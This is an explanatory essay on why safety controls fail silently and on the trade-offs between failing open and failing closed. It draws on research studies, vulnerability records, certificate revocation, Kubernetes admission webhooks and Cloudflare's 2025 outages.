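An error handler is code that runs when a program detects an error. Lines 4 and 5 of the file store's permission check are an error handler that does nothing. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five large data systems, such as the database Cassandra, in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic because all or most users lost access to the service. In 92% of those 48, the program had detected an error it could have survived,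 then handled it wrongly.

Some of these mistakes were subtle, but in 35% of the catastrophic failures they were trivial. The handler was empty, only logged the error, shut down the whole system in response to too many kinds of error, or contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". A reviewer could find these mistakes by reading the handlers, without understanding the rest of the system.

Like the reports on the six accidents, the study starts from failures that did harm, so it can't show what share of error handlers are broken. The failures were also far from silent, and they show what happens when an error triggers a dormant fault in a handler.

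In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) collected 109 cases from nine systems in which the software broke one of its own guarantees without reporting an error. For example, the coordination service ZooKeeper is supposed to delete a temporary record when the program that created it disconnects. Other programs may use that record to tell whether the first one is still running. If ZooKeeper keeps the record and reports no error, they go on waiting for a program that has stopped.

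Most of the 109 cases broke guarantees that had existed since the system's first stable release, so users had had years to come to rely on them. But Lou and colleagues chose these cases because the failures were silent, so their sample can't show how often failures are silent in general. Many of the guarantees are also unrelated to safety controls.

### Vulnerability records for failing open

A publicly reported vulnerability in a product usually gets a CVE number, and the record often also includes a CWE number for the type of weakness. CWE-636 is for products that fall back to a less secure state after an error. The number of CVEs listed under it differs between sites. One site that sorts CVEs by MITRE's CWE numbers lists 55, the newest from 5 November 2026. Another uses the same MITRE numbers and lists 53, up to 27 October. A third lists 73 under the MITRE entry, but none newer than 16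 June.

The lists of 55 and 73 clearly each lack many of the other's records. The 30 newest CVEs in the first all date from 17 July or later, so none of them can be in the second. Together, the two lists contain at least 103 different CVEs. GCVE has 129 items under MITRE's entry, but those include notices from the code-sharing site GitHub, some of which GitHub has withdrawn as duplicates.

The list of 73 shows details for its 20 newest CVEs, from January to June 2026, and 8 of them concern AI agent software. Six are for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, one is for the agent software OpenViking, and one is for a public directory of tools that AI assistants can use. Of the 30 CVEs from July to November, only one has a title that clearly concerns agent software. It is for Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating programming agents. That makes 9 of 50, or 18%. But because six of the nine are for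 OpenClaw, the share may mainly reflect how carefully people examined that project in early 2026. The count also omits nono, a sandbox tool for agents, because its GitHub notice about failing open has no CVE number.

These counts are almost certainly too low. MITRE notes that design issues are rarely reported publicly because they are hard to fix, and that few examples of CWE-636 had a CVE as of January 2008. There are more now, but MITRE's explanation still seems plausible. A company that deliberately lets its product fail open also may not consider this a vulnerability, just as MSI defended "Always Execute" as a feature.

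Classification lowers the count further. MITRE asks people to check whether a more specific entry fits before they use CWE-636, so some failures that belong to it are recorded under other entries. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025) reports a large effect for CWE-269, another broad entry, which had 219 CVEs in one year's data but would have had 633 if its more specific entries had counted towards it. GCVE lists 1,389 records under MITRE's even broader entry for protection mechanism failure.

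The largest omission is probably faults in how companies run their equipment, such as Equifax's expired certificate, because CVEs cover only faults in products.

Some of the records don't belong in a count of silent failures. One of the OpenClaw CVEs is about users being able to install a plug-in even if its security scan failed, but OpenClaw's developers rated the problem as minor partly because the failure was "visible rather than silent". Another record with this label is about an attack that makes HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords, run out of memory, and its description mentions no control that fails open.

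Other records are clear examples of silent failure. Moquette, a program that passes messages between devices, started without any access control if it couldn't load the component that was supposed to provide it, for example because the component's name was misspelt. In a router for building automation, an administrator could enter "all" to block all networks, but the router didn't recognise the word, so it blocked nothing and reported no error.

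### OWASP's data on tested applications

Security companies and other donors gave OWASP test results for more than 2.8 million applications to use in its 2025 list of risks. For each weakness, OWASP counted the applications with at least one instance, not the total number of instances. For A02, "Security Misconfiguration", it reports that 3.00% of the tested applications had one or more of the category's 16 weaknesses.

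A10, the category that includes failing open, would be more relevant, but OWASP's overview gives no such percentage for it. Even if it did, it would be hard to tell how much of that percentage was due to failing open rather than to the category's other weaknesses.

OWASP warns that its data largely reflect what companies can test automatically, and that years may pass before they can test for a weakness on a large scale. It also expects A09, the category for missing logs and alerts, will always be underrepresented in the data. A09 is on OWASP's list because practitioners voted for it in a survey.

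### Why there is no single rate

The figures have different denominators:

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weichselbaum and colleagues | Policies that don't stop injected scripts | Different policies in force that restrict scripts | 94.68% |
| Report URI | Policies with `unsafe-inline` | Policies on the top million sites | 46.8% |
| Fahl and colleagues | Apps with unsafe code for checking certificates | Popular free apps | 8% |
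| Xu and colleagues | Settings with no check at start-up | Settings that matter for reliability, per program | 14.0–93.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Catastrophic failures with a badly handled error | Catastrophic failures | 92% |
| Lou and colleagues | Broken guarantees without an error message | No total | 109 |
| CVE records | Records with the label CWE-636 | No total | At least 103 |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because web policies, apps and failure reports are different things, and a missing start-up check only makes a silent failure possible. Even the two CSP figures use different definitions of a bad policy.

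Another problem is that most of the studies examined the control but not the people relying on it. Suppose 100 sites have a policy with `unsafe-inline`. If 90 operators know that they still have work to do and 10 think they are protected, there are 10 silent failures among the operators. If the numbers are the other way round, there are 90. A program that reads the policies reports 100 in both cases. (The sites' visitors rely on the policy too, but hardly any of them know that it exists.)

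A direct way to measure silent failure would be to take a random sample of controls that their operators say work, send each one something it should block, and count how many let it through. The attempt to get vulnerable apps into Google's store used this method, but on only one control. Outsiders usually can't run such a test on backups, alarms and permission checks inside companies, and a company that tests its own controls has little reason to publish the result.

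## Why do people not notice?

GitLab's engineers worked with their database every day, yet for months nobody knew that its backups were only a few bytes long. There are four common explanations. A failed control may leave almost no evidence of the failure. Software may mislead people about what it is doing. People may stop checking a system that is usually right. Organisations may reward people for having a control, whether or not it works. All four can be true at once, but the evidence for them ranges from arithmetic to the history of a single disaster.

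### A quiet month is weak evidence

Suppose the manager of the file store thinks there is a 10% chance that the permission check is not working. Forbidden requests come at random times, on average once every two years, and any forbidden deletion that succeeds is discovered immediately. How much should a month without an incident reassure the manager?

If the check works, a quiet month is certain. If it is dead, the month is quiet as long as nobody makes a forbidden request, which has a probability of about 96%. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds that the check is dead by the ratio of these two probabilities:

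```
chance of a quiet month if the check works   = 1
chance of a quiet month if the check is dead = e^(-1/24) = 0.959

odds that it is dead, before  = 10 / 90         = 0.1111
odds that it is dead, after   = 0.1111 × 0.959  = 0.1065
chance that it is dead, after = 0.1065 / 1.1065 = 9.6%
```

The quiet month lowered the manager's estimate of the chance that the check is dead from 10% to 9.6%. If someone deliberately sends a forbidden request and the check refuses it, the estimate falls to about 0.1%, assuming the test would miss a dead check one time in a hundred. Without a test, it would take about nine years of quiet months to get that low.

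Even this is too generous to quiet months, because it assumes that a working check never breaks. If a working check has a 1% chance of breaking each month, the result changes direction:

| Time without an incident | Chance it is dead, if it can't break | Chance it is dead, if it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 month | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 1 year | 6.3% | 15% |
| 5 years | 0.9% | 22% |

The manager should be more worried after a year without incidents than at the start, though most people are probably less worried. The check has had twelve more chances to break, and the lack of incidents is too weak a sign that it still works to offset them.

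Harm can also go unnoticed, as it did at Equifax for 76 days. If only half of the successful forbidden deletions are discovered, a month with no discovered deletions lowers the manager's estimate from 10% to 9.8% in the simpler version.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern depends mainly on how rarely the control is needed. When a spam filter fails, inboxes fill with spam by the next morning and people notice. Backups and fire alarms are needed so rarely that even a perfect reasoner would learn almost nothing from daily use about whether they work. This explains why people don't discover the failure by chance, but not why they don't test for it.

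### Interfaces that mislead competent people

PayPal's programmers wrote a line that weakened a certificate check when they apparently meant to switch it on. Rare demands can't explain this mistake either, because the programmers had the code in front of them. Georgiev and colleagues blamed the library's design, but they inferred this from finished programs. An experiment can test the idea directly by giving similar programmers different libraries.

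In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues studied 256 Python programmers, most of whom programmed for a living. They gave each programmer two or three short tasks and one of five encryption libraries, assigned at random. One task was to create an encryption key and store it in a password-protected file. The instructions described an app for volunteers who collect evidence of pollution or child labour in dangerous places, where someone might confiscate and hack their devices, so the programmers had good reason to think about security. Afterwards, the researchers showed them their own code and asked whether they thought it was secure.

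Of the 396 working solutions, 78 (19.7%) were insecure although their author believed they were secure. One common mistake was to choose DES, an old and weak encryption method. All 11 participants who made it were using PyCrypto, the most popular of the libraries, and nine of them mentioned blog posts or forum answers that turned out to contain insecure examples. Their programs ran without errors because text encrypted with DES decrypts correctly, and the weakness matters only when someone tries to break the encryption.

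Checking a certificate was the hardest task. Only 22.4% of the solutions worked, and none of those was secure.

Three of the libraries were designed to be easy to use, mostly by leaving the programmer fewer decisions. On the simpler tasks, the odds of a secure solution were between 11 and 25 times as high with these three as with PyCrypto. This is good evidence that an interface affects how often people make mistakes. (It isn't perfect, since more people gave up with some libraries than with others, and those who persisted may have been better programmers. The highest figure also comes from a library with which very few solutions worked at all.)

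The evidence about false confidence is weaker. Programmers using PyCrypto seemed the most likely to believe wrongly that their code was secure, but the differences between libraries could be due to chance. A background in security made no clear difference either. A better library leads to fewer mistakes, but it is uncertain whether it also helps people recognise the mistakes they still make.

A second experiment concerned secure password storage, a control that programmers can forget altogether. Instead of storing passwords as plain text, a website should add some random text, called a salt, to each one and store a hash of the result, a scrambled value from which a thief can't easily work out the password. Users can register and log in either way, so the difference shows only when someone steals the database.

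In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day to write a social network's registration page. They told ten students to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of programming tools. Half of each group had a toolkit with a ready-made function for storing passwords, and the other half had a toolkit without one.

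| | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 10 |
| Hashed the passwords | 7 | 0 |
| Met the researchers' standard for security | 4 | 0 |

Most of the ten who had no instruction knew how to do it and could explain hashing in the interview afterwards, but the ready-made function didn't help anyone who wasn't looking for it. Nearly all of the ten agreed that their own solution was insecure. In a trial run of the study, some students read the final questionnaire, realised what was missing, and went back to add it.

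Few of these students, then, were deceived about their own code. The site's owner and users would have been, because they would have assumed that a professional had protected the passwords. Only a couple of students in the first group thought a weak method was safe. One of them used MD5, an outdated way of hashing, without a salt, but told the interviewer that MD5 was "pretty secure" with a complicated one.

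The students may have neglected security because they knew there were no real users, and many said they would have done better in a company. Naiakshina and colleagues accept that this may be true but point out that it could also be an excuse. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) makes the excuse less convincing. It summarises studies in which freelance programmers also didn't think of security without a prompt, and in which programmers who believed they were working for a company seldom stored passwords securely unless someone asked.

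Still, neither experiment included a colleague who reads the code before release, as a real company might, so the failure rates in both studies may be too high. In the encryption study they could also be too low, since the participants were volunteers with an interest in programming who had just read about confiscated devices. Studies of finished software have found thousands of Android apps with unsafe certificate checks, so such mistakes do reach users.

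Administrators have a similar problem with settings. In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (2013), Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that software developers should take responsibility for many of the mistakes they normally blame on users. The researchers' tool read the source code of a commercial storage system and six free server programs, including MySQL and Apache, and worked out about 3,800 rules for their settings, for example that a value must lie between 4 and 255. It then started each program with settings that broke these rules and ran the program's own tests.

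A good reaction would be an error message that names the setting. The tool found 743 bad reactions. In 144 of them, the program crashed, stopped or malfunctioned, so the administrator would at least have known that something was wrong. In 378, the program silently changed the setting to another value, and in 221 it silently ignored the setting. These silent reactions make up about 81% of the total.

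Squid, a program that passes on web traffic, treated any value other than "on" as off in its on/off settings, so an administrator who wrote "yes" or "enable" switched the feature off. The commercial system read a size limit of "9G" as nine bytes. Most of the settings in the study are unrelated to safety, but a program that misreads "yes" for a colour scheme will misread it for an access check too.

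Squid's developers fixed these problems quickly, but others refused. One wrote that most users never change these settings and that "Those who do, read the code." Another thought that anyone who didn't work carefully shouldn't be running a server. Xu and colleagues reply that users can't be expected to know rules that exist only in the source code, and it is hard to disagree when a program changes a setting without notifying them.

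The count of 743 doesn't show how often administrators make such mistakes, because the tool made them. To estimate this, the researchers also reviewed real support cases. Better checks and messages could have prevented between 24% and 38% of them, depending on the program. But in 18% to 38% of the cases, the setting was valid and didn't do what the administrator wanted, as when a permission was too narrow, so no error message would have helped. The paper's title is right about a substantial minority of cases. Xu and other colleagues later argued in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) that setting up a system should count as a problem of human-computer interaction.

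### People check less when a system is usually right

GitLab's staff assumed the backups were fine because no failure emails arrived. Unlike the manager in the calculation, they could have got good evidence at any time by looking at the files.

People who supervise an automatic system check it less than they should and miss its failures. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators call this automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

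In a typical experiment, published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, volunteers steered and managed the fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They missed very few when monitoring the engine was their only task, so they were able to see the failures but were mostly looking elsewhere when they had other tasks.

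Rarely checking a reliable machine can be reasonable. Someone with five jobs, one of which is monitoring a machine that is right 999 times out of 1,000, should spend most of the day on the other four. But the right amount of checking depends on how reliable the machine is now, and a person who rarely checks it has only old information about its reliability.

The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. CrowdStrike's release of its July rules looks like an example, since the company named trust in its Validator among its reasons.

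This research applies only partly to software controls. The volunteers were assigned to watch the system, and the experimenters made sure it failed while they were there. Nobody at the company with the file store is assigned to watch the permission check, and if no one ever looked at it, declining attention can't explain why they missed the failure. The research fits best where a person regularly sees some output from the control, such as a list of backups or a status page, and has learned that it is nearly always fine.

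### Organisations that reward having a control

Sociologists and safety researchers tend to look beyond the person at the keyboard for the cause. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason used the term latent conditions for weaknesses that designers and managers create long before an accident, for example by understaffing a team or buying equipment that is hard to maintain. The weakness leads to an accident only when it combines with an ordinary mistake or a fault. Unlike a latent configuration error, a latent condition can be a management decision, such as a budget. At GitLab, one latent condition was that no one was specifically responsible for the backups.

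Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how people can get used to a known fault. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and seven astronauts died. Engineers had seen damage to these rings after earlier flights, which wasn't supposed to happen. But the shuttles came back safely, and each time the engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They came to treat a warning sign as a normal result, which Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

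The engineers in Vaughan's account noticed the damage, wrote reports about it and discussed it, so their case is not quite a silent failure, though it is close. Her account fits silent failures best when some people know about a fault and others rely on the control without being told, as with the disagreement alert on Boeing's 737 MAX.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), offers a reason why a control can look fine to an inspector. He argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, that the way audits produce assurance is open to question, and that audits often have unintended effects on the organisations they examine. According to LSE, auditing has spread far beyond its old role as a neutral way of gathering and presenting evidence.

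Suppose an auditor visits the company with the file store on Wednesday, two days after the policy service stopped responding. The auditor's form has the question "Does the company restrict who may delete files?" The manager shows the written policy and a status page showing "Permission checks: on". Both are real, and the company passes. On Thursday, Ben deletes the folder. The company would have failed if the form had required the auditor to test a forbidden request, but such a test takes longer and may need someone who understands the file store.

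The audit has also made things slightly worse, because the manager now has a certificate as assurance that all is well. Next year's budget will probably go to the controls on the audit form. Similarly, several students in the password experiment expected that an employer would ask for security explicitly if it mattered, or that a supervisor would check.

All this is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than the fame of these ideas suggests. Maltby acknowledges in *There is no such thing as audit society* that Power's terms have spread through the social sciences and into quality journalism, but her title makes clear that she is not convinced.

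Explanations that start from a disaster have a more general problem. An investigator who knows that Challenger broke apart can search years of reports for remarks about the rings, and will find them. Suppose that 8 out of 10 companies that lost their data had tolerated failing backups. If 8 out of 10 companies that never lost any data had tolerated them too, this doesn't explain why only some companies lost data. A history of one disaster contains only the first figure. Vaughan's account makes the second seem quite likely to be high, since she describes engineers following their organisation's normal rules.

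### Which evidence supports which explanation?

GitLab's backups fit all four explanations. The company rarely needed the backups, the lack of emails was misleading, the staff had got used to assuming that all was well, and no one had the job of checking. Someone who already favours one explanation will find it confirmed here, but a single case can't show which one mattered most.

The evidence that libraries affect mistakes comes from experiments, which can separate causes by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. It is therefore stronger than the evidence that audits affect controls.

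| Kind of evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Daily use gives little information when demands are rare | Why nobody tests the control |
| Experiments with programmers | Libraries and instructions affect how many mistakes people make | How many mistakes a company would catch before release |
| Wrong settings tried on real programs | Software often hides a mistake from the person who made it | How often administrators make such mistakes |
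| Experiments with people who supervise machines | People miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention | What happens when nobody has the job of watching |
| Histories of disasters | How an organisation came to accept a fault or overlook it | Whether other organisations did the same without a disaster |

Researchers can't randomly assign companies to good and bad cultures, but they could test controls directly as well as study disasters. They could send forbidden requests to controls at companies that have passed the same audit and at companies that have never had one. If the audited companies' controls blocked no more of these requests, Power's argument would have much firmer support.

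## Should work stop when a control breaks?

If the file store's check had failed closed, it would have stopped Ben, but also Ana, who was allowed to delete folders. Developers of similar products have made opposite choices about whether to fail closed, and both sides have good reasons.

Apart from the old rule of fail-safe defaults, the main reason for failing closed is that nobody can get past a control by breaking it. Another reason is that people notice when the control breaks. Portal, a small open-source program that checks what people run on a Kubernetes cluster, blocks everything by default when it breaks. Its developers explain in *Fail-closed semantics* that a broken copy would otherwise be "silently absent", whereas an operator whose work stops finds out "within minutes instead of months".

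The main reason for failing open is that nearly all requests are legitimate, so blocking them all can do more damage than the control prevents. Failing closed would also take the file store down whenever the policy service was down. Sometimes the people who have to repair a control must get past it first.

### What each choice costs

Suppose a control is down, and a share p of the actions that arrive is harmful. Each harmful action that gets through costs H, and each legitimate action that the control wrongly blocks costs c. For an average action:

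```
cost of failing open   = p × H
cost of failing closed = (1 − p) × c

failing closed is cheaper when p × H > (1 − p) × c
```

Suppose one deletion request in 1,000 is forbidden (p = 0.001) and each blocked legitimate request wastes one euro of a colleague's time (c = 1). Out of 1,000 requests, failing open lets one harmful deletion through, and failing closed blocks 999 legitimate ones. Failing closed is cheaper only if H, the cost of one harmful deletion, exceeds 999 euros. Deleting the company's accounts would probably cost more than that, but deleting a folder of old party photos wouldn't.

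This assumes that both failures last equally long, which is wrong if one of them is silent. Suppose blocked colleagues get the check repaired within an hour, while a check that lets everything through stays broken for a month, or 720 hours. Failing closed is then better if H exceeds 999/720, or about 1.39 euros. So in this example, the case for failing closed depends mostly on nobody noticing the open failure. If an alert got the open check repaired within an hour too, the threshold would return to 999 euros.

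Blocking some actions also does more harm than blocking others. Ana can delete her folder tomorrow, but a nurse who can't open a patient's record may not be able to wait.

### When an attacker breaks the control

In the rule, p is the share of actions that are harmful while the control is down, which can differ greatly from the yearly average. Suppose the file store gets 100,000 requests a year, 100 of them harmful, and the policy service is down 1% of the time.

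| | Legitimate requests while it is down | Harmful requests while it is down | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service fails at random | 999 | 1 | 999 |
| An attacker makes it fail | 999 | 100 | About 10 |

In the second row, the attacker floods the policy service until it stops answering and then sends all 100 harmful requests. The yearly average is still 0.001, but p during the failures is about 0.09. A manager who used the average would set the threshold for H a hundred times too high.

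Failing closed lets anyone who can flood the policy service stop everybody's work. An attacker might use this for blackmail, though it wouldn't help them steal anything.

### Revoked certificates

Web browsers faced this problem for years. If someone steals the private key for a website's certificate, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, or declare it invalid before it expires. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asked the authority whether the certificate had been revoked while it was opening the connection. If no answer came, browsers normally accepted the certificate. Engineers call this soft-fail, and they call rejecting the certificate hard-fail.

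Adam Langley, the Google engineer who explained Apple's skipped signature check, gave the reasons for soft-fail in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014). Revocation queries sometimes get lost. Hotel Wi-Fi often has an encrypted login page but blocks everything else, including OCSP servers, so under hard-fail a guest could not log in. Hard-fail would also let an attacker take many websites offline by overloading a single certificate authority's OCSP server.

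But Langley thought soft-fail made the check useless. In an earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between the user and the site, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi network or controlling a country's cables. That attacker can usually block the OCSP query too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

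Langley argued that the check also doesn't stop attackers who control only the traffic near the website and can't block the query. They can send the browser an OCSP answer saved before the revocation, because answers stay valid for several days. They can also get a new certificate, since authorities often confirm who owns a site by looking for a special page on it.

The cost rule alone might have favoured soft-fail, because bad networks, rather than attacks, probably caused most unanswered queries. But by Langley's argument, a check that fails open may not be worth running at all. In 2012, a successful query took a median of about 300 milliseconds and let the authority see which site the user was visiting. If the attackers who matter can switch the check off, users accept the delay and loss of privacy without getting useful protection. Chrome stopped making these queries by default in most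 cases.

The argument depends on how the attack works. Langley made an exception for signed programs that arrive by email. Someone who can send an email can't necessarily block an OCSP query, so a soft-fail check makes that attack considerably harder.

Some people still thought hard-fail was practical. Firefox offered it as an option, and GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, a page from a small software company, recommended it. GRC had used hard-fail since it became available and had "never encountered a single problem". GRC's experience shows that hard-fail can suit people who know what to do when a page won't load, but it's weak evidence that it would suit millions of hotel guests. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also wants hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible", but without slowing connections or revealing more private information than necessary, according to its *CA/Revocation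 Checking in Firefox*.

Another strict design, OCSP Must-Staple, made the website responsible for fetching the answer. The certificate contained a marker telling the browser to insist on a recent OCSP answer from the site itself. Few sites used it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, wrote in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that a very small percentage of its subscribers asked for the marker, and that it would refuse such requests from 7 May 2025.

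Browsers replaced OCSP with a list that they download in advance. Langley announced one for Chrome in 2012. An attacker can block an OCSP query during the attack, but to keep a revocation off the list, the attacker has to block every update from the moment of the revocation. According to Langley's paraphrase in ImperialViolet (2014), GRC made a related point in defence of soft-fail, that a user who downloads a list on a safe network still has it when an attack comes. The list protects the user as long as it is recent and includes the certificate.

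Chrome's list includes about 1% of all revocations (35,000 of four million), according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Firefox's system, CRLite, includes every revoked certificate in the public logs of issued certificates. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop OCSP queries for ordinary certificates in version 142. CRLite updates every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day, while the certificate authorities' full lists total 300 MB. As Firefox moved 80% of its checks to CRLite, the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

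Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, along with the cost of running the service, which handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year. The industry's rule-making body had already made OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

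The changeover seems to have caused its own silent failure. A user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates, because new certificates no longer supported OCSP and that version of Firefox had no working replacement.

### A setting in Kubernetes

When someone asks a Kubernetes cluster to start or change a program, the request goes to the API server. The API server can pass it to an admission webhook, a separate program that approves, rejects or modifies requests. A setting called `failurePolicy` determines what happens if the webhook crashes or doesn't answer within the time limit, which is ten seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. The API server rejects the request if the setting is `Fail` and lets it through without the webhook's check if the setting is `Ignore`.

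Kubernetes uses `Fail` by default. Gatekeeper and Kyverno both enforce a company's rules through such webhooks, but Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* gives `Ignore` as the default in version 3.17, while Kyverno's *Policy Settings* gives `Fail`. An administrator who switches from one tool to the other may therefore change what happens when the control breaks, even after copying all the rules.

Gatekeeper's developers explain how `Fail` can lock a cluster. If the cluster loses all its machines, including those running Gatekeeper, the administrator can't add a new one. The API server rejects the request because Gatekeeper doesn't respond, and Gatekeeper can't start without a machine to run on. The administrator can fix this by deleting the webhook's configuration, since the API server accepts that change without calling any webhook. The repair is simple for someone who knows it, and iximiuz Labs'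 *Lesson in Kubelings* teaches a similar one as an exercise. But if another program automatically restores deleted configurations, the cluster may lock again.

`Fail` can even block requests under a rule that was never meant to block anything. Kyverno's audit mode should only record violations, but it could still reject requests when a dependency, such as the store that holds program images, was unavailable. Repo One's *feat*, a proposed change on a US Defense Department code site, therefore sets all audit rules to `Ignore`. This seems clearly right, because audit rules let harmful requests through even when they work.

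Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends `Ignore` for webhooks that modify requests, followed by a separate check of the result. Suppose one webhook fills in a missing security setting and a later check requires that setting. If the webhook breaks, `Ignore` lets requests continue to the check, which rejects those without the setting. The guide also recommends using Kubernetes' built-in rule language where possible. The API server evaluates those rules itself, so there is no separate program to crash.

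### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management component estimates how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. It relies on a file of traits to look for, which Cloudflare updates every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The component could handle at most 200 traits, and the new file had more. Cloudflare (2025) reported different effects in different parts of its network:

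| Part of the network | What happened |
|---|---|
| Newer traffic software | It crashed, and visitors saw error pages. |
| Older traffic software | It gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. |
| Login check for companies' internal applications | Most new logins failed, and none of those users got in. |
| Spam filter | It lost a source of information and became less accurate. |

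Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The program crashed because it had no instructions for a file that was too large, so it failed closed by accident. Failing closed was probably wrong for this control, because a few hours of unwanted bots usually cost a shop less than a few hours without customers. For the login check, failing closed was probably right, since failing open could have let strangers into companies' internal applications.

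According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's own security systems, which still worked, slowed the repair of an outage by keeping engineers from reaching the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare bot test that the outage had disabled.

A second outage, on 5 December, affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers had used a kill switch, which quickly turns off a misbehaving rule, on a certain type of rule for the first time, and this exposed an old bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that features meant to make a system more reliable also make it more complex and can create new kinds of failure.

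In its report on the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) said it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical traffic systems. If a configuration file was faulty, the software would instead log the error and either return to a known good state or let traffic through without a score. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that the work was finished. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, as it already did with new software. It has also set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using emergency access in April.

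Failing open suits the November fault because Cloudflare's own database caused it, so an attacker couldn't choose when it happened. It would suit a firewall less well if an attacker could crash its rules with a request. The firewall software described in Networking Incubator's *Configuring Failure Policies* blocks all traffic by default after such an error, but administrators can choose "allow" if availability matters more to them.

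### Between open and closed

One compromise is to fail open and raise an alarm. If the file store's 100 harmful requests a year arrive at random and an alert gets the check repaired within an hour, the chance that a harmful request arrives in that hour is about 1.1%. But an attacker who caused the failure will send one in the first minute, and the folder will be gone before an engineer reads the alert. Someone also has to set up the alarm. Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric* describes a Kubernetes counter for requests that a broken webhook let through, but the counter doesn't alert anyone by itself. Gatekeeper's developers rely on an audit to find forbidden programs that got into the cluster while the webhook was down. The audit can find a program that is still there, but may miss one that copied a database and disappeared before the audit ran.

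A control can also fall back on its last good configuration, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale" and now tries first. If the file store kept a copy of Sunday's rules, it could go on allowing Ana and refusing Ben after the policy service stopped on Monday. This works badly when the newest change matters. If Ana lost her right to delete folders on Monday morning, Sunday's rules would still allow her to delete them. The attackers Langley describes, who send an old OCSP answer, exploit the same weakness. A stored copy therefore needs an age limit, and once it expires, the control has to fail open or closed. Certificates that are valid for only a few days have this limit built in and fail closed when they expire. Langley thought they might be the eventual solution to revocation.

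A third option is to block only irreversible actions. This applies the cost rule to each kind of action separately. Suppose restoring a wrongly deleted folder from the file store's recycle bin costs 50 euros, while a wrongful permanent deletion costs 10,000. With p = 0.001 and c = 1, the expected harm from allowing a request is 0.05 euros for a move to the recycle bin and 10 euros for a permanent deletion, compared with about 1 euro for blocking it. While the policy service is down, the store should therefore let people move folders to the recycle bin but not empty it.

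It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible or critical. Reading a document changes nothing in the file store, but if a competitor reads it, that can't be undone. Gatekeeper's developers describe the same difficulty for administrators who use `Fail` but want to exempt everything the cluster needs to keep running. For example, a ConfigMap normally stores settings and looks harmless to block, but some parts of Kubernetes use one as a lock to choose which copy of a program is in charge.

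## How can a failed control be found before it is needed?

The file store's manager learned almost nothing about the permission check from a month without incidents. A test in which the check refused one forbidden request would have been strong evidence that it worked. Chemical plants and oil platforms run such tests, called proof tests, on a schedule, and engineers have a simple formula for how often to run them.

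### How often to test

Suppose a control has dangerous undetected failures, which disable it without warning, at a constant rate λ. Suppose also that engineers test it at regular intervals of length T, and that each test reveals any failure, which they repair at once.

```
chance of a failure between two tests   ≈ λT
average time from failure to next test  ≈ T/2
share of the time the control is dead   ≈ λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2
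```

In their Norwegian course slides, *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand get the same result by averaging, over the interval, the chance that the control has already failed. The approximation works when λT is small.

If a control fails once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. With yearly tests, it is not working about 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5% of the time. Weekly tests reduce this to about 0.1 × (1/52) / 2 = 0.1%.

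Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how often the control is needed. The file store gets a forbidden request once every two years, while a filter in front of a public website might have to block 300 malicious requests a day.

| Test every | Dead for | File store misses a demand | Website filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5% | Once in 40 years | 5,475 requests a year |
| Week | 0.1% | Once in 2,100 years | 105 requests a year |
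| Day | 0.014% | Once in 14,600 years | 15 requests a year |
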